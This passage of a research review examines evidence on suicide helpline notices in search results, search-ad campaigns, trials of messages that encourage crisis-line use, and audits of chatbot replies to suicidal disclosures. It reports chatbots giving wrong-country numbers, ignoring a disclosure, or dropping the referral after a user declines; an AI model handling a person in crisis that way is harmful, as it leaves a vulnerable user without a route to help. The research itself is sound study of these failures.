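The main study of what people do after seeing a notice is *Do Search Engine Helpline Notices Aid in Preventing Suicide?* (Cheng and Yom-Tov, 2019). Yom-Tov worked at Microsoft, which owns Bing, and the study used ten months of Bing searches from the United States, Britain, Hong Kong and Taiwan, beginning in November 2016. It also included Google searches, taken from the logs of a browser toolbar whose users had agreed to share their searches. Cheng and Yom-Tov identified queries of the kind that trigger a notice and checked whether the same people went on to make more searches about suicide.

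Of the people who clicked on the notice, 38.6 percent searched again, compared with 40.1 percent of those who did not click. If clicking made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large 42 percent of the time (P = .42). The comparison is between people who clicked and people who did not, although the paper's abstract presents it as a result about *displaying* the notice. The two groups probably differed from the start, since someone who clicks on a helpline notice may be more open to help or in more trouble.

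The comparison also had less statistical power than would be expected from its sample of 49,950, because only about 780 people (1.6 percent) appear to have clicked. The paper doesn't report this number, so it is estimated here from the test statistics. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from about 5 percentage points fewer repeat searches among those who clicked to 2 points more, so the data are consistent with either a modest benefit or none.

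Fewer searches might not be a good sign anyway. The count of later suicide searches includes both searches for a hotline and searches for a method. People might stop searching because they feel better, because they have found what they wanted, or because they have harmed themselves. Cheng and Yom-Tov raise the last two possibilities to explain why people who used some of the most explicit phrases were less likely to search for methods later.

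The biggest gap in the data is phone calls. A person who dialled the number without clicking would appear in the logs as someone who ignored the notice. If that person felt better after the call and later searched for a therapist who treats suicidal thoughts, the notice might even appear to have failed.

### Why the regression cannot isolate the notice

Cheng and Yom-Tov also tried to measure the effect of displaying the notice, using about 20 million observations from Bing. They used logistic regression to estimate how each of several factors changed the odds that a user would click a given search result. The factors included the page's rank, its attitude to suicide, the user's region and whether Bing displayed the notice.

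At the time, Bing displayed notices in the United States and Britain but not in Hong Kong or Taiwan, so region almost completely determined whether a user saw one. If people in Hong Kong and the United States clicked on different results, the cause might be the missing notice, the language, the available websites or any other difference between the two places. The model cannot separate these possible causes.

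Its coefficient for the notice is 9.3, and its coefficients for Hong Kong and Taiwan are −10.0 and −10.1, all with standard errors of 34. The notice coefficient is nearly the opposite of the other two because raising it and lowering them by the same amount fits the data equally well. On this scale, a coefficient of 0.7 doubles the odds of a click. The 95 percent interval for the notice runs from about −57 to 76, which includes every possible effect, from eliminating clicks to guaranteeing them. More data of the same kind would not help, because the notice and the region would still vary together.

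The toolbar logs allow a better comparison, between people in the same place. In Hong Kong and Taiwan, Google displayed notices and Bing did not. In Taiwan, 75.5 percent of Google users and 80.1 percent of Bing users made further suicide searches. In Hong Kong, the figures were 75.0 percent for Google and 69.6 percent for Bing. Neither difference was statistically significant, but the samples seem to have been tiny. The Hong Kong percentages are consistent with just 28 people on Google and 23 on Bing.

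The study concludes that notices are not associated with harm and that any benefit to search behaviour is small, but the data are too weak to support either conclusion with much confidence. People in the study who saw a larger share of anti-suicide pages in their results were more likely to search for prevention resources over the next week (hazard ratio 1.18). This is only a correlation, but it is a reason to pay attention to the results below the notice too.

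### Google's 9 percent

The only published figure on calls comes from Google. In November 2010 its chief health strategist, Roni Zeiger, said the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline had reported a 9 percent increase in "legitimate calls" since the notice appeared that spring, according to Medical News Today. Search logs don't record calls to the helpline, and an increase of that size would matter.

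But Google gave no call numbers, no dates for the comparison and no definition of "legitimate", and it had no control group. Calls might have been rising already, or press coverage of the new feature might have made the Lifeline better known. Some callers would presumably have found the number in the ordinary search results without the notice. The notice may well have caused some of the increase, but the figure can't show how much.

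Later papers have not always been as cautious about this evidence. In their drug study, Haim and colleagues write that displaying the notice "has been shown to increase" calls, but they cite only Google's announcement. A year later, in their 17-country audit, the same three researchers more fairly described that evidence as anecdotal.

The 9 percent figure is consistent with the search logs. A notice could bring a helpline many extra calls even if only a small share of the people who see it call, so the average user's searches could stay the same.

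Google's uneven rollout could have produced much better evidence of the notices' effect on calls than a single percentage from one country. Google extended its emergency notices to 13 more countries in November 2010, and the Canadian notice arrived some time between the 2017 and 2021 audits. Helplines keep monthly call counts, so researchers could compare calls before and after each launch, using countries where nothing changed as controls.

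Any such estimate would also have to account for changes in the notice. In July 2022 Google added an option to chat with a counsellor to the American version, as Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Updates Suicide Prevention Box With New Options* (2022) shows. The following year it added prewritten messages that users could send to ask for help, according to Fox 5 DC's *Google to add pre-written text prompts to suicide-related search results*. Both additions make it easier to get help without a phone call, and both came after Google reported its 9 percent and after Cheng and Yom-Tov collected their data.

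### Advertisements that lead to a helpline

Search advertisements come closer to connecting a display with a call, because the advertising software counts both. Onie, Berlinquette and colleagues (2023), in *Suicide Prevention Using Google Ads*, paid for an advertisement to appear when people in the United States searched for any of 28 suicide-related terms or similar phrases. It led to a simple page with a link to the Lifeline. Over 16 days in October and November 2019, the results were:

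- 16,505 displays;
- 664 clicks, or 4.0 percent of displays;
- 101 calls, or 15.2 percent of clicks and 0.6 percent of displays.

Each call cost the campaign $13.57. The researchers point out that these rates are higher than the average for online advertising, but that average comes from businesses selling ordinary products, so it is a poor guide to what a crisis referral should achieve. The rate of one call per 163 displays is more useful as a rough measure of uptake. It may understate the share of people who called, since one person can trigger several displays and some searchers were probably students or worried relatives.

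The number of *extra* calls is unknown because the campaign had no control group. Onie and colleagues argue that the advertisement helped whether or not Google's own notice was on the page, because the people who used it had either passed over the notice or would otherwise have seen no number. This argument leaves out people who would have called the number in the notice if they had not seen the advertisement first. This may have happened fairly often, since the American audit, which began on the day the campaign ended, found the notice after 99.7 percent of plain harmful searches.

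The advertisement at least suggests that one box with a phone number is not enough for everyone. Some people may skip the box because they have learned to ignore anything that looks like a banner. Others may want to know more before they call, and the advertisement told them that the hotline was anonymous and open around the clock.

### Who clicks

The same paper describes a second campaign, in Australia in March 2022, with 120,881 displays. Its advertisements did not mention suicide. They led to a website with stories from people who had been suicidal, calming activities and links to support services. The researchers sorted the search terms into groups, and the click rates differed:

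| Type of search | Example | Displays | Click rate | Engaged with the site, as a share of clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help-seeking | "suicide help" | 9,079 | 6.33% | 29.7% |
| Low-risk | "feeling so alone" | 108,219 | 5.11% | 21.9% |
| Explicit high-risk | "I want to die" | 3,369 | 3.50% | 31.4% |

People who searched in the most explicit terms were the least likely to click, but those who did click were about as likely to engage with the site as the help-seekers. "Engaged" is a broad measure that includes anyone who stayed for more than two minutes, opened the list of services, downloaded a file or clicked to call a service, so the results don't show how many people contacted a service.

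The paper calls this campaign a randomised controlled trial, but the researchers randomised only the landing page. People who had already clicked the advertisement saw either a general version of the website or one tailored to their age group. Nobody was randomly assigned to see no advertisement, so the trial can't show whether advertising leads more people to seek help.

The tailored landing pages did slightly worse than the general page among people with low-risk searches and made no clear difference for the others. Even this comparison is doubtful. A random, even split should have sent about 3,100 people to each version, but the paper's table lists about 2,840 clicks for the general page and 3,390 for the tailored ones. Chance would almost never produce an imbalance that large.

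A campaign can also draw many clicks but very few conversations with a counsellor. In Quebec, search advertisements for a suicide-prevention website drew clicks from 13.7 percent of people who saw the anxiety campaign and 9.5 percent of those who saw the depression campaign. *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of Suicide.ca, Quebec's Digital Suicide Prevention Strategy Platform* reports that 0.38 percent of clicks from those campaigns led to a crisis chat, compared with 1.93 percent of clicks from a campaign about suicide. The American page offered little except the Lifeline, while the Quebec site also had fact sheets, which may have been all that many visitors wanted.

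### Whether to use the word "suicide"

Some people with experience of suicidal thoughts had advised the Australian team to name suicide openly, while others worried that the word would put off people who did not think of themselves as suicidal. For *The Effect of Explicit Suicide Language in Engagement* (2024), Onie, Armstrong and colleagues tested explicit wording in a second set of advertisements in August 2022. These advertisements closely matched the March set but opened with phrases such as "Are you feeling suicidal?"

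Each side seems to have been right about some of the searchers. With the explicit wording, the click rate fell from 5.11 to 2.77 percent for low-risk searches but rose from 6.33 to 8.85 percent for help-seeking ones. For explicit high-risk searches it rose from 3.50 to 4.93 percent, a difference just short of statistical significance. (One paragraph of the paper swaps the last two pairs of percentages, but its later tests show which is which.) The share of high-risk displays that led to engagement with the site nearly doubled, from 1.10 to 2.13 percent, though the second figure represents only about 19 people.

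The researchers ran one version of the wording in March and the other in August rather than randomising them, so anything else that changed between those months could have affected the results. But the click rate fell for low-risk searches and rose for the others, which a general change in how often people click would not easily explain. That makes the pattern more believable than a simple before-and-after difference. The fall for low-risk searches isn't necessarily a loss, because some people who searched for "debt" may have clicked in March without realising that the site was about suicide.

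A later trial in Australia tests the message itself. People who click on an advertisement answer a question about whether they have sought help. Those who have not sought help are randomly assigned to see either messages that address common reasons for avoiding it or a generic message. The trial was still running when Onie and Larsen (2024) described it in *Using Optimised Google Ads Campaign to Reach those Under the Radar*, but they reported a pilot in Indonesia in which 85 percent of the people who had never told anyone about their suicidal thoughts "reached out" after seeing the site.

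That figure calls for caution because the pilot had no reported comparison group, and everyone in it had already clicked on an advertisement and answered questions. The project's registration, *Identifying and Reaching Individuals who have not sought Help for Suicide* (2023), counts opening a chat app as seeking help from a peer, whether or not the person sends a message. The Australian trial's main outcome is this kind of engagement, not a change in health. Its results do not seem to have been published yet, since *Using Google Search Ads to Promote Lethal Means Safety in Military Veterans* (2026) mentions only the team's two earlier studies on suicide prevention.

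### From a search page to a conversation

Any chatbot that relies on a word list probably has some of the same gaps in coverage. A developer who writes the list in English and translates it later is likely to repeat Google's problems with Hindi and Spanish. Extra words should be less of a problem than they were in Google's searches, because a keyword trigger matches its phrases anywhere in a message.

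A conversation also gives the software more context. AI Overview responds to each search separately, while AI Mode keeps a record of what the user said earlier. In the tests by Common Sense Media, AI Mode gave a hotline or medical referral for 96 percent of the prompts about suicidal thinking. AI Overview responded to 71 percent of explicit statements and about half of the indirect ones. Memory may explain part of that gap, but the two features could differ in many other ways.

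The fixed notice is more reliable than an AI-generated response. Google can check its number once and show the same one to everybody. AI Overview and AI Mode sometimes recommended an eating-disorder helpline that had stopped working in 2023, and they could respond to the same disclosure with a hotline one time and a list of links the next. A chatbot can avoid giving outdated numbers by taking them from a maintained list, even if the model writes the rest of the message.

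It is harder to say whether uptake would be similar among chatbot users. Someone who types a search query may only want information, while someone who confides in a chatbot has already chosen to talk about the problem. That person might be readier to talk to a counsellor, or might feel they already have someone to talk to. We can't tell which is more likely from the click rates on search pages or the rate of one call per 163 displays.

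Search engines and chatbots also differ in what people see if they ignore the referral. A search user sees a page of links below the notice. Borge and colleagues read the top results for their queries and judged that 7 percent of Google's and 22 percent of Bing's encouraged suicide or discussed ways to do it. A chatbot user sees the chatbot's own reply, and the referral may matter more if that reply is harmful than if it is good.

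Like Cheng and Yom-Tov, chatbot operators have difficulty seeing whether people phone a helpline. But a chatbot, unlike a search engine, can ask the user later in the conversation or the next day whether they called and how it went. Some people won't answer or won't tell the truth, but even incomplete answers would be better evidence of contact than a count of clicks.

The case for showing the notice as widely as possible depends partly on the format. Arendt and Scherr (2017), in *Optimizing Online Suicide Prevention*, argue that a false alarm does far less harm than a missed case. This is easy to accept on a search page, where a person who does not need the notice can scroll past it to the results. But a chatbot that replaces its answer with a scripted referral withholds what the user asked for, and it may do so several times in one conversation.

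## Trials of getting people to use a referral

Search logs can show who clicked on a helpline notice, but not why others did not. Several research teams have assumed that people often have a specific reason for not contacting a crisis line, and that the reason is sometimes a misunderstanding, such as a belief that the counsellor will send the police. A barrier-reduction intervention is a short exchange in which a person is asked why they will not use a service and given a response to that reason.

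Randomised trials on an app, on social media and on a helpline's website have tested ways to improve the usual referral. All compare a plain referral with one meant to work better, rather than with no referral. They can show whether a minute or two of extra text gets more people to make contact, which was the weakest step in the invented example of 10,000 chatbot users.

### The Koko trial

In 2017 Koko was a peer-support service that people used through messaging apps such as Facebook Messenger. Users posted short descriptions of stressful situations, and other users helped them see those situations differently. Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock tested a barrier-reduction intervention there in *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment* (2019). Koko collected no personal details, but in a separate survey that year its users were 18 years old on average,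 and about two-thirds were female.

Over six weeks in August and September 2017, Koko's software randomly assigned 39,450 new users to one of two versions of the service. It assigned them at sign-up because Koko's existing tool for comparing features such as colour schemes worked that way. About three-quarters of the users posted something, and a classifier flagged 1,580 of them as possibly in crisis based on their posts. The trial's results cover only these 1,580 people, 805 in the control group and 775 in the treatment group.

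For the classifier, a crisis meant a possible risk of serious, imminent physical harm, either self-inflicted or through someone else's abuse. If its confidence was above 0.95, the system acted on the classifier's decision alone. Otherwise three trained moderators reviewed the post, usually within two minutes. The researchers checked the classifier against about 10,000 posts that trained coders had labelled:

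- sensitivity was 0.64;
- specificity was 0.98;
- positive predictive value was 0.90.

The classifier missed more than a third of the posts that the coders considered a crisis, though Jaroszewski and colleagues call its performance excellent. The positive predictive value is also specific to the test sample, in which, judging from the other figures, roughly one post in six was a crisis.

Koko messaged each flagged user to ask what was troubling them. About two-thirds agreed they were in crisis, most often because of suicidal thoughts or self-injury. The rest said the software had made a mistake or they had been writing about someone else. The researchers kept everyone in the trial, reasoning that people might deny being in crisis because of the same fears that put them off crisis services.

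Both groups then saw a list of crisis services suited to their country and problem. The control group went straight back to Koko. The treatment group first saw the question "Be honest, how likely are you to try the resources I just shared?" Anyone who answered "very likely" also went back to Koko. The others saw a menu of five reasons for not using a crisis service and could tap any of them to read a short reply. The reply about the police, for instance, said that crisis lines send emergency services in less than 1 percent of cases.

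Only 21.8 percent said they were "very likely" to use the services. The others could choose more than one reason:

- they just wanted to chat (53.1 percent);
- they didn't want the police called (42.5 percent);
- their thoughts were too intense (30.7 percent);
- they didn't trust professionals (19.7 percent);
- they didn't have a phone (13.7 percent).

The most common reason for not using a referral, just wanting to chat, is a problem for the method because it doesn't necessarily come from a misunderstanding about crisis lines. The person may simply prefer to stay where they are, and a chatbot makes that easy.

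The researchers based the menu on 245 earlier users' explanations of why they had avoided the services. They deliberately left out one of the most common reasons, that the person was not really in danger and could cope alone. Koko could not tell whether this was true, and contradicting someone who was right might have put them off seeking help.

### What Koko's users reported

Five hours after showing the list, Koko messaged each user to ask, "Did you try any of the resources I sent you?" Of the 1,580 users, 652 replied. The numbers who said yes are calculated from the paper's percentages.

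| | List only | List plus question and replies |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged users | 805 | 775 |
| Answered the follow-up | 327 | 325 |
| Reported using a resource | 130 | 159 |
| As a share of those who answered | 39.8% | 48.9% |
| As a share of all flagged users | 16.1% | 20.5% |

Among those who answered, people in the treatment group were 23 percent more likely to report using a resource (risk ratio 1.23, 95 percent confidence interval 1.03 to 1.46). If nobody who failed to answer had used a resource, as assumed in the last row of the table, the rates were 20.5 percent in the treatment group (159 of 775) and 16.1 percent in the comparison group (130 of 805). At those rates, Koko would have to treat about 23 people for one more of them to use a resource.

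The ratio of those two percentages is about 1.27, but the paper reports 1.20. The 1.20 is probably an error, because the paper's number needed to treat, 22.93, matches the percentages. The difference between the groups is statistically significant either way.

When people named the service they had used, it was usually a text line. In the control group, 14.4 percent reported using one, compared with 18.5 percent in the treatment group. For a suicide hotline, it was 4.6 and 5.2 percent, or about 15 and 17 people. These differences between the groups are small enough to be due to chance. But since so few people used a hotline, a referral to young people should probably make the text option at least as prominent as the phone number.

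### Missing answers and self-reports

Of the flagged users, 58.7 percent never answered the follow-up. They were split almost evenly between the groups and resembled the people who answered on the few characteristics Koko had recorded, though slightly more of them were at high risk (50.6 percent, compared with 45.8 percent of those who answered). The researchers also estimated the missing answers statistically and got nearly the same result. But these estimates could use only what Koko had recorded, and people who had a good experience may have been more willing to answer.

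A modest difference among the users who didn't answer could cancel the effect. If the control users among them had used the resources about 7 percentage points more often than the treated users, the overall rates of use would have been the same. The data contain no evidence that this happened, but they can't rule it out.

The result also depends on people reporting their own behaviour accurately. The same bot that recommended the resources later asked whether people had tried them. In the treatment group it had also pressed people to use them, which may have made "yes" feel like the polite answer. "Try" is also vague, since someone who opened a crisis line's website and closed it again could truthfully say yes.

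One finding suggests that the question about using a crisis resource was an imprecise measure. Among people who had told Koko they were *not* in crisis, 40.7 percent later reported using a resource, close to the rate for everyone else. Jaroszewski and colleagues infer that some of them had been in crisis after all. They may be right, but the same pattern would appear if people answered the question about resource use loosely.

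It is also unclear which part of the intervention worked. Users in the treatment group were asked about their intentions and also received replies to their concerns, and asking people whether they will do something may itself make them more likely to do it. In the treatment group, 69.0 percent of the "very likely" users and 43.3 percent of the others reported using a resource. The researchers did not ask the control group about their intentions, so they had no comparable figure for reluctant users in that group.

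If the control group had the same share of "very likely" users, and those users were just as likely to follow through, then roughly 32 percent of its reluctant users used a resource. The replies would then have raised the rate among reluctant users to about 43 percent, which would be a worthwhile gain. However, neither the reasons people tapped nor the number of replies they opened predicted whether they used a resource. That would be surprising if the replies caused the gain, though the subgroups were too small to settle the question.

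### A one-minute response on social media

*Improving uptake of mental health crisis resources* (Cohen, Dobias and colleagues, 2023) reports a second trial, which found a much larger difference. Social media platforms flagged users as possibly in crisis and referred them to Koko, which randomly gave them either the usual referral to the 988 hotline or a one-minute "enhanced crisis response", a single-session intervention (a programme that people complete in one sitting). In the enhanced group, 78.0 percent reported using the resources they were given, compared with 38.6 percent in the control group. These percentages and the test statistic are consistent with 71 of 91 people in the enhanced group and 34 of 88 in the control group.

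The gap of 39 percentage points is more than four times the gap in the first Koko trial. One possible explanation is that the two groups had different resources. Cohen and colleagues describe the usual response as providing the hotline, and in their abstract they compare how many people used "the resources provided to them" without establishing that both groups got the same ones. They also frame the study as a comparison of ways to provide resources, so the options may have differed.

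If the enhanced response included something easier than contacting a hotline, such as a self-help exercise, the two percentages measure different behaviour, and the trial does not show that one minute of text doubles the number of people who contact 988. Offering the easier option might still be a good idea.

The trial also measured hopelessness, which the first one did not. Ten minutes after the response, hopelessness had fallen about a third of a standard deviation more in the enhanced group (d = −0.35). The 95 percent confidence interval runs from −0.67 to −0.03, so the true effect could be moderate or close to zero. A person who feels less hopeless for ten minutes may be safer for those minutes, but the measurement came too early to show whether the improvement lasted.

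Robert Morris, a co-founder of Koko, is an author of both papers, and Koko delivered the intervention in both trials. Koko was a for-profit company providing safety services to large social networks in the first paper and a nonprofit by the second. The trials needed Koko's involvement because an outside researcher could not have randomised its users, but Koko also had an interest in showing that its product worked.

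### The Dutch helpline trial

An independent test came from the Dutch organisation 113, whose website has an anonymous self-test for suicidal thoughts that about 3,800 people take each month. Around 70 percent score in the severe range, but fewer than 10 percent go on to the page about contacting the helpline. *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline* (Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues, 2024) tested whether an intervention modelled on Koko's would raise that number. This is the study mentioned earlier that found a gap between intentions and clicks.

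The researchers recruited 1,222 people with severe suicidal thoughts, excluding anyone who said they were very likely to contact the helpline. Everyone chose a reason for not wanting to talk to a counsellor. The control group then read the website's standard advice, while the intervention group read a reply to the reason they had chosen, with quotations from counsellors and from someone who had sought help. At the end, everyone chose between two buttons, "exit" and "helpline".

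The tailored replies did not lead more people to choose the helpline. Among the 772 people who finished, 33.1 percent of the intervention group pressed the helpline button, compared with 35.7 percent of the control group (odds ratio 0.87, 95 percent confidence interval 0.64 to 1.18). The rates fall to 20.0 and 23.5 percent if everyone who left early is counted as not having pressed it, as in the stricter Koko calculation.

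The trial did not replicate Koko's effect, and it was large enough for this result to be informative. The upper end of its confidence interval corresponds to a gain of about 4 percentage points, less than half of the 9 points in the Koko trial. A small benefit is still possible, since the ranges of plausible effects in the two trials overlap.

The Dutch trial used software to record which button people pressed, so people couldn't distort its outcome by exaggerating to please a bot, as they could in Koko's. But someone who closed the page and called the next morning would count as a failure. Koko's follow-up usually came about 11 hours later, so it could have caught that call.

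The control groups also differed. In the Dutch trial, both groups had to say how likely they were to make contact and what was stopping them, so only the reply differed. In the Koko trial, only the treatment group got the questions. If being asked led Koko's users to use the referral, the Dutch trial would have found no difference even though the method worked, because both of its groups would have benefited.

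There is a hint of this in the Dutch figures. About a third of each group pressed the helpline button, compared with the fewer than 10 percent of ordinary test-takers who visit the contact page. However, the difference could also be because the people in the trial had volunteered for it, or because a final page with only two buttons is hard to overlook. A trial that left out the questions for one group, or changed only the buttons, could separate these explanations at little cost.

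The replies did raise people's stated likelihood of contacting the helpline later, from an average of 2.41 to 2.78 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.40 to 2.55 in the control group. Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) similarly note in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* that efforts to encourage help-seeking have improved attitudes but not, on average, behaviour. Chatbots rarely use the method of asking about barriers. In the same study, only 2.0 percent of the replies that urged outside help after a refusal did so.

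Dutch participants also gave different reasons from Koko's users. The most common, chosen by 27 percent, was that their problems were not serious enough, although everyone in the trial had scored in the severe range. Koko's researchers had left a similar reason off their menu, so a chatbot that copied Koko's five replies would have none that addressed it.

### When the offer is repeated

Each person in the trials saw the intervention once. Some of the Koko researchers later joined a team that adapted it for repeated use. Coppersmith, Bentley and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Real-Time Tool for Promoting Crisis Resource Use for Suicide Risk (ResourceBot)*, studied 74 American adults who had recently had suicidal thoughts. For two weeks, they answered up to six short surveys a day on their phones. When someone rated their intent to kill themselves above 1 out of 10, a tool called ResourceBot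 offered crisis services, asked about barriers to using them and responded to those barriers. It did this at most once a day.

Thirty-six people received ResourceBot a total of 221 times. They opened and submitted it 87 percent of the time, though they often skipped some questions. An hour later, the researchers asked them in a follow-up survey whether they had used a crisis service. None of the 165 answers was yes. In the separate daily surveys, three people reported using some kind of crisis resource, one of which was group therapy.

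The study had no control group, so it can't show whether ResourceBot had a small effect. But the difference from Koko's 48.9 percent is too large to be explained by sample size. Timing may account for part of it, since people have less time to make contact in an hour than in half a day. ResourceBot's follow-up also had an 86 percent response rate, compared with 41 percent for Koko's. A low response rate can exaggerate use if people who used a service are more likely to answer.

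The participants were also different. A third had called a crisis line before, and on average they rated its helpfulness at 1.1 out of 5. Participants' most common reason for not using a service after ResourceBot was that they didn't think it would help. A barrier-reduction message can correct a mistaken belief about the police, but someone who called a crisis line and found it useless isn't mistaken about that experience. Coppersmith and colleagues suggest offering such people other support, including coping skills, alongside the hotline.

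### Offering more than a hotline

The blogging platform Tumblr had already tried something similar. *Single-Session Interventions Embedded Within Tumblr* (Dobias, Morris and Schleider, 2022) describes a system in which more than 1,300 keywords triggered the referral, including slang, altered spellings and plain terms such as "depression". Users who searched for one of them saw links to crisis lines and other resources and received a direct message from Koko's chatbot. Those who replied described a recent problem, and classifiers then directed them to crisis lines, peer support or one of three mini-courses lasting five to eight minutes.

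In this system, the keyword trigger can be broad because it only has to identify people who might want support. Classifiers make the finer judgements later, using a fuller description that the person has chosen to give.

Users completed the courses 6,179 times in about a year. Hopelessness fell by 0.81 and 0.88 standard deviations after the two courses that measured it. After the third course, which was for people who self-harm, self-hatred fell and the desire to stop self-harming rose.

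These figures probably overstate the benefit. Tumblr users who finished a course answered the same questions immediately before and after it, and the study had no control group. Between 43 and 75 percent of the people who started a course didn't finish it, and the researchers have no results for them. Anyone who found a course upsetting or pointless probably quit before the end.

The evidence is better for the longer versions of two of the courses. Dobias and colleagues cite a randomised trial with 2,452 adolescents in which a 20- to 30-minute version of one course reduced depressive symptoms three months later, compared with a supportive control programme. The Tumblr study did not measure whether anyone contacted a crisis line, so it does not establish whether the mini-courses made people more or less likely to use the hotline.

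*Encouraging the use of the Veterans Crisis Line among high-risk Veterans* (Ilgen, Price and colleagues, 2022) tested a more intensive approach in a trial with 307 US veterans who had recently been in hospital for a suicidal crisis and had not contacted the line in the past year. In a single session, a therapist explained how the line works, discussed the veteran's views of it and then placed a practice call with them. In initial analyses, fewer veterans in the group given this session than in the comparison group reported suicidal behaviour over the next 12 months.

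That outcome is closer to saving lives than a click or a reported call, and the practice call is promising because veterans find out what a call is like instead of guessing. But the session also gave them a therapist's attention at a dangerous time, which may have helped whether or not they later used the line. A text message with the same information could not be expected to work as well. Bornheimer, Lapidos and colleagues (2026), in *Preparing an Intervention to Increase Engagement*, have since begun adapting the session to 988 for people with schizophrenia and related disorders, though their study was qualitative and did not test the session's effect.

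### A trial due to report in 2027

There is still little evidence on messages alone. Only three of the 24 studies in the review by Spahn and colleagues, which covered research up to September 2025, concerned outreach messages. *Social Media–Based Professional Intervention vs Resource Provision for Youth With Suicidal Ideation* (Morgiève, Leloup and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger trial, under way in France, that compares human contact with a list of resources.

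The participants are 18 to 25 years old, have had suicidal thoughts in the past week and have contacted the project through Facebook Messenger. Software randomly assigns half of them to a web page listing suitable services, including the national suicide prevention helpline. The other half hear from a nurse or psychologist, who assesses their risk, discusses what is keeping them from care and gradually moves them to phone calls and then to local services. The main outcome is the intensity of suicidal thoughts three months later.

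With 386 participants, the trial should be able to detect a difference of 2 points on a scale that runs from 2 to 25, assuming that no more than 20 percent drop out over three months. That looks optimistic, because the Koko trial lost 59 percent by its follow-up and the Dutch trial lost 37 percent within minutes, although the €20 voucher that the French participants receive may help. The French participants know which group they are in, and those who have had a clinician's attention may rate their thoughts more favourably as a result.

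Morgiève and colleagues had recruited 375 people by December 2025 and expect to publish the first results in early 2027. Because the participants made contact themselves, the findings may not apply to people who see a referral they never asked for. But this trial should show how people fare three months after getting only a list of services, compared with people who got a clinician, which neither the Koko trials nor the Dutch one could show.

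## What happens when a user declines the referral

A person can ignore a helpline notice above a page of search results, but a chatbot user can type "no thanks", and the software then has to reply. Such refusals are probably common. People with suicidal thoughts tend to refuse or avoid help, which researchers call help negation, and Nepal and colleagues note that people with more severe symptoms tend to be the least willing to seek it.

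### From missing numbers to near-universal referrals

Not long ago, many chatbots failed before offering a referral that the user could decline. In a 2025 study, Pichowicz, Kotas and Piotrowski sent 29 chatbots messages adapted from the Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale, which progressed from depressed mood to an imminent suicide attempt. Scienceline's *Mental health chatbots struggle with suicide warning signs, study finds* (2026) reports that 24 were mental health products and five were general-purpose chatbots, including ChatGPT and Gemini. The researchers rated 15 of the 29 "marginal", 14 "inadequate" and none "adequate".

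The standard required more than a referral, since 23 of the 29 apps did suggest emergency care. But 18 of those 23 first gave numbers for another country. According to Wroclaw Medical University's *AI in Mental Health Crisis*, most gave American numbers, and only just over half of the apps gave the right one even after the researchers entered a location.

A reporter for The Verge ran a smaller test from London in December 2025. ChatGPT and Gemini promptly listed accurate British services, and the lists changed correctly when the reporter used a VPN to appear to be elsewhere. A new Replika character ignored the disclosure, chatted about its own name, and gave British services only when the reporter asked again. Other products gave no number or one for the wrong country.

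By September 2026, the major models routinely made the initial referral. Nepal and colleagues ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots from eight companies. The chatbots gave a referral in every conversation, 99.7 percent of the time in the first reply, and nearly all of the referrals named a specific service.

Some of this progress is probably real, but the studies aren't directly comparable. Pichowicz and colleagues mostly tested mental health apps, while Nepal and colleagues tested models from large AI companies. They also sent every message in English from Virginia. They recorded whether a reply named a service, not whether the number suited the user's location, so their audit would not have caught a chatbot that gives American numbers to everyone.

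*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) gave 25 models a harder test. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's side of 718 conversations, along with criteria for a good final reply to each. In 35.3 percent of the conversations where a model met every criterion for recognising the crisis, it still missed at least one step towards help, such as referring the user to the specific crisis service the clinician had called for.

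The model offered no route to human help in only 5.5 percent of those incomplete conversations, or about 2 percent of all the conversations where it fully recognised the crisis, so the two studies' results are closer than they first appear. However, its final reply offered no route in 18 percent of the incomplete conversations, which means that in roughly one in eight, the model had pointed to help earlier but stopped by the end.

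### Ten refusals, then medieval history

Nepal and colleagues audited chatbots to examine what comes after the first referral. They began each conversation with one of 15 openers, five for each of three levels of severity: passive ideation, active ideation and intent to act. They used each opener ten times with each chatbot, for a total of 150 conversations per chatbot.

When a reply contained a referral, the simulated user declined it, starting with "No thanks, I'd rather keep talking to you." The user kept declining until a reply came without a referral or the user had refused ten times. The user then asked to talk about something else and sent ten lines about medieval history.

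The main outcome was persistence, the number of refusals after which a chatbot still recommended outside help. The study defined referrals broadly, counting even a passing reminder that 988 exists or a suggestion to be near another person. One language model classified each reply during the conversation, and a second coded the transcripts afterwards. Their labels for whether a reply contained a referral matched 98.6 percent of the time.

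Average persistence, measured in refusals, ranged from 0.01 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to 9.94 for Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash. Eight of the 17 chatbots dropped the referral at the first refusal in at least half of their conversations. In 27.4 percent of all conversations, the chatbot still gave a referral after the tenth refusal. Flagship models were no more persistent than cheaper ones.

A chatbot could drop the referral after a single refusal. In one conversation, Claude Opus 5 answered a disclosure with crisis numbers for the United States and Britain. When the user declined, it replied, "Okay. I'm here, and I'm not going anywhere." In the same message it asked about safety but didn't mention outside help.

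### Repeating the number or asking about safety

Persistence alone is a poor measure of how well a chatbot handles a refusal. The table shows six of the 17 chatbots, ordered from most to least persistent. The first four columns of figures are percentages of replies to refusals, and the last is a percentage of conversations.

| Chatbot | Urged outside help | Asked about safety | Asked about barriers | Offered to keep talking | Referred again after the topic changed |
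|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99.9 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 0.7 | 99.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 94.5 | 97.0 | 1.6 | 94.6 | 89.3 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 78.1 | 99.2 | 0.0 | 94.6 | 54.7 |
| ChatGPT default model | 43.1 | 98.4 | 0.8 | 100.0 | 34.0 |
| GLM 5.3 | 28.5 | 79.9 | 12.2 | 96.7 | 8.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.6 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 76.0 |

Gemini 3.7 Flash recommended outside help in almost every reply but rarely asked whether the user was safe. All 1,491 of its replies that contained text were different, so it wasn't pasting in a stock message. Claude Opus 5.5 asked about safety every time but dropped the referral.

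A chatbot can repeat the referral and still offer to continue the conversation. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna usually did both in the same reply, and also asked about safety. In 97.3 percent of its replies, it advised the user to move away from anything they could use to harm themselves. Like almost all the other chatbots, it did not ask why the user did not want help.

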